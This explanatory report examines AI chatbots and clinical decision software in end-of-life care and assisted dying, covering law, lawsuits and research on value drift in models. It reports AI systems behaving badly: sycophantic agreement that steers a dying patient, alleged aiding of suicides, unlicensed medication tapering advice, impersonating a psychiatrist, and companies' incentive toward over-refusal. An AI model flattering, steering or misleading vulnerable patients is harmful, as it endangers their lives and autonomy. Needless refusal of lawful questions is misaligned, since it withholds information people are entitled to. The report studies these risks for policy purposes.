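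In California, a chatbot that explains the state's assisted-dying law to Helen is arguably not producing suicide content, because that law doesn't count the deaths it permits as suicide. But a company's lawyers may not want to rely on this argument. If the company wrongly treats Helen as suicidal, she gets a crisis line number she doesn't need and is unlikely to sue, but if it wrongly treats Tom as a patient with a legal question, it may face a wrongful-death claim. These laws therefore give companies a strong reason to refuse too often. Legislators could weaken that reason by stating that accurate information about lawful end-of-life options is allowed.

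Such a provision should not remove the duty to check for danger. Allison Crawford, chief medical officer of Canada's 9-8-8 suicide crisis helpline, told the parliamentary committee that 7% of the helpline's contacts mention assisted dying. Of these people, 74% had thought about suicide in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other callers and texters. People who contact a crisis line are much more likely to be suicidal than people who ask a chatbot a legal question, so the 74% figure would not apply to the latter group. But it does show that someone who mentions assisted dying may also need urgent help.

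Rules for what the company must do after detecting danger are harder to get right. One Virginia bill, which legislators sent for study instead of passing, would have required a company to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. This could save Tom if he were alone. But 24 hours is far too long for someone in immediate danger, and if the chatbot mistook Helen's refusal of treatment for a crisis, a police officer might arrive at her hospice bed. A duty to alert others would require a much more accurate judgment of danger than a duty to show a helpline number.

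### When software counts as a medical device

Hospital software comes under different rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

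The points score in the Tennessee trial fits this exemption fairly easily, since an oncologist can check the points. Penn's mortality model fits less easily, because a doctor can see the risk score but can hardly retrace how the model reached it. The FDA revised its guidance on such tools in January 2026. How it treats a product also depends on what the maker says the product is for.

The exemption for clinicians does not cover a tool for patients, but such a tool may not be a medical device at all. ED GOAL-AI, for example, leaves diagnosis and treatment to doctors. Makers of general-purpose chatbots can also argue that their products are not intended for medical use, even though many people ask them medical questions. Regulation therefore depends heavily on a company's stated purpose for its product, and the chatbot Helen consults at home may face less medical regulation than a simple calculator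 in her hospital.

The European Union's medical device law covers more kinds of software because it lists prediction and prognosis among medical purposes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into the highest-risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, and it then needs an independent body's approval before sale. The EU's AI Act is also due to require human oversight, record-keeping and controls on training data for many such devices.

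Software that judges capacity for assisted dying could fall outside these categories. A mistake could be fatal, which suggests the strictest regulation. But a developer might argue that the software diagnoses nothing, because capacity is a legal matter and not a disease, and that assisted dying is not a treatment. A regulator might reject that argument, especially if doctors used the software in a clinic. Legislators who allow such tools should settle the question in the statute before any are used on patients.

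The AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a chatbot that steered a patient towards death, and it covers harmful effects as well as deliberate aims. But a court would first have to decide that the chatbot's ordinary agreeableness was a manipulative technique.

### What the lawsuits are testing

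Because prosecutors would have to prove intent, families have mostly turned to civil courts, where they can win by showing that a product was defective or that a company failed to take reasonable care. The claims in this table are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

| Case | Main legal theory | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, over the death of a 14-year-old | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
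| Raine v. OpenAI | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | OpenAI denied responsibility, November 2025 |
| A Canadian mother's suit against OpenAI over her daughter's suicide | That ChatGPT aided the suicide | Filed June 2026 |
| Three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old | Negligence | Filed October 2026 |
| A suit against OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy | Practising medicine without a licence | Filed October 2026 |

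The Garcia case produced the most important ruling in the table. Product liability law traditionally covers physical goods, and Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her reasoning, so other judges can choose whether to follow it.

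Under a design theory, a family can point to features such as sycophancy or weak safeguards without showing that any one sentence was unlawful. They still have to show that the design contributed to the death, which is difficult because suicide rarely has a single cause. JCOTS finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause such harms across the population, but a court could still find causation in an individual case based on a long record of conversations.

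The legal theories are spreading to newer suits. The Canadian mother's case joined what Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* calls mounting litigation. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs in the three October suits, says that the suits are in San Francisco County Superior Court and that two of them concern mental health harms to people who did not die.

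The epilepsy case may matter more to dying patients than the others, although it does not concern suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the woman's parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine by drawing up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If courts accept this theory, companies will have reason to separate general information from instructions for a particular patient. A chatbot could still tell Helen what palliative sedation is, but would leave changes to her medicines to her care team. That seems sensible, as long as companies do not refuse every question from someone who mentions an illness.

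State governments are suing under related theories, which do not require proof that a chatbot caused a death. JCOTS reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company misled consumers into thinking ChatGPT had clinical expertise. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

In the EU, families may soon find such claims easier to bring. A new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. A court can presume a defect if the evidence makes one likely and the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove.

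### A lawful death after a chatbot's advice

These suits concern deaths outside any assisted-dying law. Suppose instead that Helen lives in New York and that a chatbot agrees with her every night for two months that her daughter would be better off without her. She asks for assisted dying. Two physicians and a psychologist find that she has capacity and is acting voluntarily, but none of them asks about the chatbot. After her death, her daughter finds the conversations.

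The clinicians would probably not be liable. As McArdle and colleagues explain, New York protects healthcare providers who comply with the Act in good faith, but not those who violate it. The company could not easily claim that protection, because it is for people who provide or refuse care. But it could argue that Helen was already dying, that three professionals had confirmed her free choice, and that the final decision was hers. A court might also award little, because damages often depend on how long the person would otherwise have lived.

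Official records would not show the chatbot's influence either. New York requires the death certificate to list the underlying illness as the cause of death, which protects families' life insurance. Helen's certificate would list her lung disease. If her daughter could not open the account, people might never learn what the chatbot had written.

The best chance to discover it would be while Helen was alive. The meeting where her doctor records her oral request would be a natural time to ask about chatbots. If she mentioned what one had written about her daughter, the doctor could suggest that she ask her daughter directly.

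## Whether automation changes the values behind these decisions

If Helen's doctor asks her about the chatbot, her answer may explain her decision. But if the same chatbot nudged three in every hundred patients towards one choice, no single doctor would notice, and each of those patients could give a believable account of how they decided.

Value drift is a gradual, unchosen change in the values that guide decisions. A model's values drift if a new version unintentionally weighs comfort against longer life differently from the old one. Patients' and doctors' values drift if a model's advice changes what they think matters, and a hospital's values drift if relying on software changes what its staff usually do. Some drift may be for the better, but nobody has had to defend the change because nobody chose it.

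### What models favour now

A language model picks up moral leanings from its training text, and its developer then changes them by rewarding some answers over others. Even if the developer never considers ventilators, training the model to avoid causing harm could make it less likely to recommend turning one off.

Models have strongly favoured assisted dying when asked to choose a side. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked five models to choose between two neutrally worded positions on each of 107 disputed issues. On medical aid in dying, 98.9% of the answers were in favour and 0.7% were against. The models also took the "pro" side on most other issues, so part of this result may reflect a habit of agreeing. Newer models have since replaced all five. A model's general opinion about assisted dying is also weak evidence of what it would advise Helen to do.

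Dilemmas about particular patients are more informative. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, including the Harvard bioethicist Brendel, gave 12 models and 25 US doctors 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. One case was about whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. But when asked about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. They were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors.

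The researchers then used these choices to estimate how much weight each doctor or model gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 44% of the weight, while four of the models gave it only 6% to 13%. Such a model might press Helen to accept a breathing tube she had refused. The other eight models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on which values each option is labelled as serving. When other doctors relabelled the options, only two models kept the same ranking of all four values, though the models that had differed most from the doctors mostly still did.

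Replacing one company's model with another's could change a hospital's advice. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 short dilemmas and found that they disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In 13 of the 27, a small, older model was the only one that differed. The other four disagreed among themselves in the remaining 14, about a quarter of the 59 cases.

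Models can also differ in how much treatment they recommend before they know what the patient wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) had four models rate their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. When the patient stated a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on average. That may be too little for a patient who cares far more about comfort than about living longer. The study was a pilot with two patients' cases, and nobody has checked the models' ratings against doctors' judgments.

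### When the wording changes the answer

Suppose a model recommends against starting a breathing machine for Helen, but also recommends against stopping it if doctors have already started it. Whether she spends her last weeks on the machine then depends on whether an emergency doctor started it in the first ten minutes, even though English law treats stopping life support the same as not starting it.

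*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for this preference for doing nothing. It used two versions of 218 moral dilemmas, one in which something happens only if a person acts and one in which it happens unless a person stops it. A model that answers based on the outcome should change its answer from yes to no between versions. Instead, the eight models recommended doing nothing both times in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. The model with the lowest rate recommended acting both times in 23% of them. These were mostly small or older models, and the researchers had selected dilemmas likely to bring out the problem, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering helped.

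The values a model favours can also depend on who it is told is making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models favoured autonomy when the prompt said the patient was deciding, the patient's welfare when clinicians were, and fairness to everyone when a committee was. A hospital could therefore change the advice about Helen by telling the software that it was assisting a committee, and the person who wrote that instruction might think of it as a technical detail.

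Studies disagree about how easily changes in wording alter a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgment. Chandak and colleagues found that rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when they asked again without rewording it. Reversing the values at stake changed 23%. The second study used newer models, and the doctors' cases gave them more detail. A hospital would still need to test the wording it uses.

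In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions from international values surveys in the languages of the countries surveyed. Its answers varied by language, but on personal and bioethical questions, including euthanasia, they clustered around the values typical of rich Western countries. A family could therefore get advice in fluent Tagalog or Arabic that reflects a view of a good death the family doesn't share. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also found that models understated how much societies differ in what they accept.

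### How a model's values can shift

The simplest way automation can change these values is through a model update. When a company replaces its model, the hospital's software can give different advice the next morning even though the hospital has changed nothing. Behaviour can change a lot between versions. For example, Claude's share of appropriate responses in difficult real conversations about mental health and suicide roughly doubled between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wanted that improvement, but an update can also change behaviour its developer was not measuring.

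Most of the research compares different models at one time, so there is little direct evidence of how advice about dying changes from one version of a model to the next. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) provides indirect evidence by comparing the basic concerns behind models' moral judgments, such as care and fairness, with those of a representative sample of people. The differences grew as the models became more capable, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a more capable version will share its doctors' priorities more closely.

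Retraining a model on past decisions can strengthen a tendency already in them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records in which doctors usually stopped treating patients over 85 whose kidneys had failed. The model recommends stopping treatment for the next such patient, and a busy doctor agrees. That decision enters the records, so the pattern is slightly stronger when the hospital retrains the model. After several rounds, the records may seem to show that doctors agree about these patients, even though many were only accepting the model's recommendations.

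Prince and colleagues describe the same self-fulfilling prophecy in predictions of death rather than in decisions. They propose giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and suggest that large data sets could help identify patients whose doctors saw no AI prediction or continued treatment despite one. Identifying these patients requires the hospital to record who saw a prediction and when. It also becomes harder over time, because the more often doctors follow the software, the fewer independent decisions remain.

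Records can also mislead a model about the reasons for a decision. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when they are withholding it mainly because of its cost. If doctors write "futile" in the notes, a model will learn a budget limit as though it were a medical fact, and may keep applying it after the budget has grown.

In assisted dying, AI would also be learning from a very small pool of practitioners, a problem Baroness Berridge raised in the House of Lords. The doctors who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. In a survey described by BMJ Group, 72% of non-religious doctors considered euthanasia a good option for themselves, compared with 40% of doctors with a strong faith. If mostly non-religious doctors took part, a model trained on their assessments would rarely learn from a doctor inclined to hesitate. With so few practitioners, one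 or two busy ones could also supply a large share of the cases.

Adding the missing doctors' opinions would not fully solve this, since some of them oppose the law and might reject every patient. A better source might be a varied panel of doctors willing to apply the legal criteria to anonymised cases, whatever they thought of the law. The developer would still have to decide what to do when the panel disagreed.

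### What advice does to the people who take it

Helen may not have a settled view about breathing machines when she asks a chatbot about them. The chatbot selects the options, puts them in order and describes one as "aggressive" and another as "gentle". She uses the same words with her daughter, then with her doctor, who records them as her own view. If thousands of patients consult the same system, its emphasis could spread without anyone having argued for it. Basu quotes a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models might end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies".

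*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT advised people on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and its advice influenced people's judgments either way, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much it influenced them. The chatbot is long out of date and the dilemma was hypothetical, so the experiment can't show how far a patient would follow advice about her own treatment.

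Defaults have changed the choices of real patients. In a trial published in 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues gave people with serious lung disease advance directive forms with one option already ticked. Of those whose forms had comfort care ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 43% of those whose forms had life-extending treatment ticked. The forms were on paper, but a chatbot that drafts a directive also sets a default every time it fills in a line for the patient to correct. Helen deleted the invented sentence about nursing homes from her draft, but a more tired patient might have left it in.

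Advice does not always have this much effect. The 51 oncologists who saw an algorithm's survival estimates became more accurate about prognosis but hardly changed what they recommended. Doctors may accept a machine's facts more readily than its recommendations. The people who trained an AI agent in Singapore were a little more flexible and sometimes accepted a recommendation opposite to their own first choice.

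Whoever supplies a chatbot's sources may also influence its users. Triedman and Shmatikov gave models arguments of the kind a web search might find, and the models' positions changed. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position on political issues, but it stopped refusing once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. If Helen's chatbot searches the web before answering a question about assisted dying, its answer may depend on which campaign group's page it finds first, so campaigners on both sides have a reason to write for chatbots.

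A sycophantic chatbot would instead strengthen whatever view each patient already had. Patients' average view might stay the same while they became more certain and less willing to listen to their families.

Not every change of mind is drift. If Helen learns from the chatbot that a breathing machine will not cure her lungs and then decides against it, the chatbot has helped her. Researchers could separate the effect of information from the effect of steering by giving two groups of patients the same facts in a different order or in different words. If the groups chose differently, the presentation would be the cause.

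### How a hospital comes to rely on software

Hospitals usually introduce software as an aid that staff can ignore. But agreeing with it may take one click, while disagreeing requires a written explanation. After the software has been right a few dozen times, checking it feels like wasted effort, and staff start to defer to it, a tendency known as automation bias. Mitsuyama and colleagues note that other researchers have documented this bias among clinicians who use decision support. Managers may then treat the recommendation as normal practice and ask why a doctor departed from it.

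People who check less also get less practice. The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopies. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had been using AI to help find precancerous growths. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. Talking about death is a different skill from spotting a growth, but it also depends on practice. If software summarises every patient's wishes, a young doctor may never learn to ask what Helen means by "a burden".

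Responsibility can weaken in the same way. *Algorithmic care* (Batôt and Belli, 2025) assesses software in end-of-life care by the ethics of Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who supports voluntary euthanasia. It describes a US cancer practice where a model identifies patients at high risk of dying within 30 days and sends recommendations, such as hospice, to a care coordinator. The recommendation may arrive before the patient has said what she wants. Singer holds clinicians responsible for every outcome they can foresee, whether they act or not, and thinks following a protocol does not reduce that responsibility. On his view, a hospital would be responsible for the foreseeable effects of its software on patients' care, a conclusion someone can accept without sharing his support for euthanasia.

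Financial incentives can push the drift in one direction. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model that consistently favoured more treatment, or less, could therefore affect a hospital's finances. Managers could change the hospital's policy on treating dying patients without ordering anyone to save money, by trying several products and buying one because it was associated with shorter stays in intensive care.

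### A small lean that doctors rarely override

If software favors one option, its effect depends on how often doctors overrule it. Suppose a hospital's doctors advise 1,000 patients a year for whom comfort care and further treatment are both reasonable, and without software they recommend comfort care to 500. The hospital then introduces software that gives the same recommendation as the doctors for 900 patients but recommends comfort care for the other 100, for whom the doctors would have recommended further treatment. If the doctors overrule it for only ten of those 100, they recommend comfort care to 590 patients, or 59% instead of 50%.

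This would be hard to see from inside the hospital. The average doctor would recommend comfort care to about 12 patients a year instead of 10, and override the software once every five years. The hospital could truthfully report that its doctors accept 99% of the software's recommendations, and many people would take that as evidence that the software is good.

Suppose the developer retrains the software on these decisions, doctors come to see the new rate as normal, and each new version goes another ten percentage points beyond it. The table shows the rate of comfort care recommendations, which started at 50%.

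| Disputed recommendations that doctors override | After one version | After two versions | After three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 51% | 52% | 53% |

Nobody has shown that drift builds up like this in a real hospital, and a developer could prevent it by checking every version against the original cases. The calculation also doesn't show which rate is right. If the doctors had been pressing treatment on patients who did not want it, 59% could be an improvement. A lean towards more treatment would build up in the same way, and patients would spend longer on machines they might have refused.

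### The pandemic's blanket notices

Institutions' values can shift quickly without any AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors and care services in England, under pressure, applied do-not-resuscitate notices to whole groups, such as care home residents or people with learning disabilities, without discussing them with each person. Such a notice tells staff not to attempt CPR if the person's heart stops. It can be good care for a frail patient who has talked it over with her doctor, but professional bodies and the care regulator said that spring that applying notices to whole groups was unacceptable.

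The notices were at least on paper, so a relative could find and challenge one. If a hospital lowered the threshold at which its software recommends comfort care, the change would affect every patient at once, and a family would see only a doctor's recommendation. An emergency might also sway the software's recommendations. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that models accepted limits on people's rights more readily in scenarios about natural disasters than in those about civil unrest or everyday life. A hospital should therefore decide before a crisis who may change a threshold, and require that person to publish the reason.

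### Doctors vary and drift too

People who defend automation can fairly question whether doctors share a stable set of values for it to drift from. Among the doctors Chandak and colleagues tested, a patient's recommendation would often have depended on which doctor she saw. Doctors' views also differ between countries. prolekare.cz's *Euthanasia at the Request of Patients With Dementia?* describes a survey in which 44% of physicians accepted euthanasia for patients with dementia, ranging from 23% in Switzerland to 66% in the Netherlands. Doctors' values can also drift without anyone recording it. The researchers behind the survey that BMJ Group describes think doctors are probably influenced by what is normal where they work.

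Software is easier to examine than doctors are. A hospital can give a model the same 50 cases every night, change one detail at a time and keep the old version for comparison. Each doctor in the study by Chandak and colleagues needed about an hour to answer the cases once, and would remember some of them the next time. If an audit finds that a model gives too little weight to what patients want, the developer can try to correct it everywhere the model is used, whereas persuading thousands of doctors to change their habits may take a generation.

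These are good arguments for using software that somebody actually audits. They are weaker if a company changes its model without notice or won't let outsiders test it. Variation among doctors also gives patients some protection. If Helen's doctor is unusually keen on treatment, she can ask for a second opinion, and across a city the keen doctors and the cautious ones partly balance out. If every doctor in the city consults the same model, the second opinion may repeat the first, and the model's tendency toward or against treatment doesn't balance out across the city.

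Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the 12 models as a group were less varied in their values than the doctors. They discuss showing clinicians answers from several models, which would restore some of this variety. But somebody would have to choose the models and decide what to do when they disagreed. Three models with similar values might also make one view look like a consensus. Disagreement between models might be most useful as a sign that the choice depends on values and the doctor needs to ask the patient.

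### What monitoring would track

A hospital can't detect drift unless it measures its decisions before it introduces the software. It would then need to keep several records.

| Where drift may occur | What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers to a fixed set of cases before every update, in each language patients use, with both "start" and "stop" wordings | The advice changes although the facts are the same |
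| Patients | Their wishes before and after using a chatbot, and which sources they consulted | Choices follow the order or wording of the options |
| Doctors | Their own view, recorded before they see the software's | They give up their view more often, without giving a reason |
| The hospital | Rates of each decision by patient group, time spent talking with patients, and spending | Rates change after an update or a budget cut |

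The hospital should calculate the override rate only from cases where the doctor's first view differed from the software's. In the example hospital, that rate would be 10%, which is much more informative than the 99% acceptance rate. Doctors should also decide some cases without the software, so that they stay in practice and the hospital has independent decisions for comparison.

Small shifts in these decisions are hard to distinguish from chance. If a hospital compares 1,000 decisions from before it adopted the software with 1,000 from after, the rate of a given choice could easily differ by four percentage points through luck. A rise from 50% to 59% would stand out, but a rise to 52% would not. An individual doctor with 20 patients a year could learn almost nothing from her own figures. Hospitals would have to pool their data to detect a gradual change. They would also need a comparison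 with hospitals that had not yet adopted the software, since patients' preferences change and patients may be sicker one winter than the last.

Buyers need some of this information before they choose a product. Basu collected data for a proposed "Values In the Model" label, which would disclose a system's leanings. A single score per model would not be enough. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations a full point more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient, so neither rating would be much use to Helen's lung doctor. Mitsuyama and colleagues also want researchers to report the exact version they tested, because the next update could make a label out of date.

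When the figures change, somebody has to find out why. A rise in comfort care could mean that doctors have begun asking patients what they want, or that they have stopped asking because they already have an answer from the software. Reviewers who had no part in buying the software could read a sample of the disputed cases and talk to the patients or their families.
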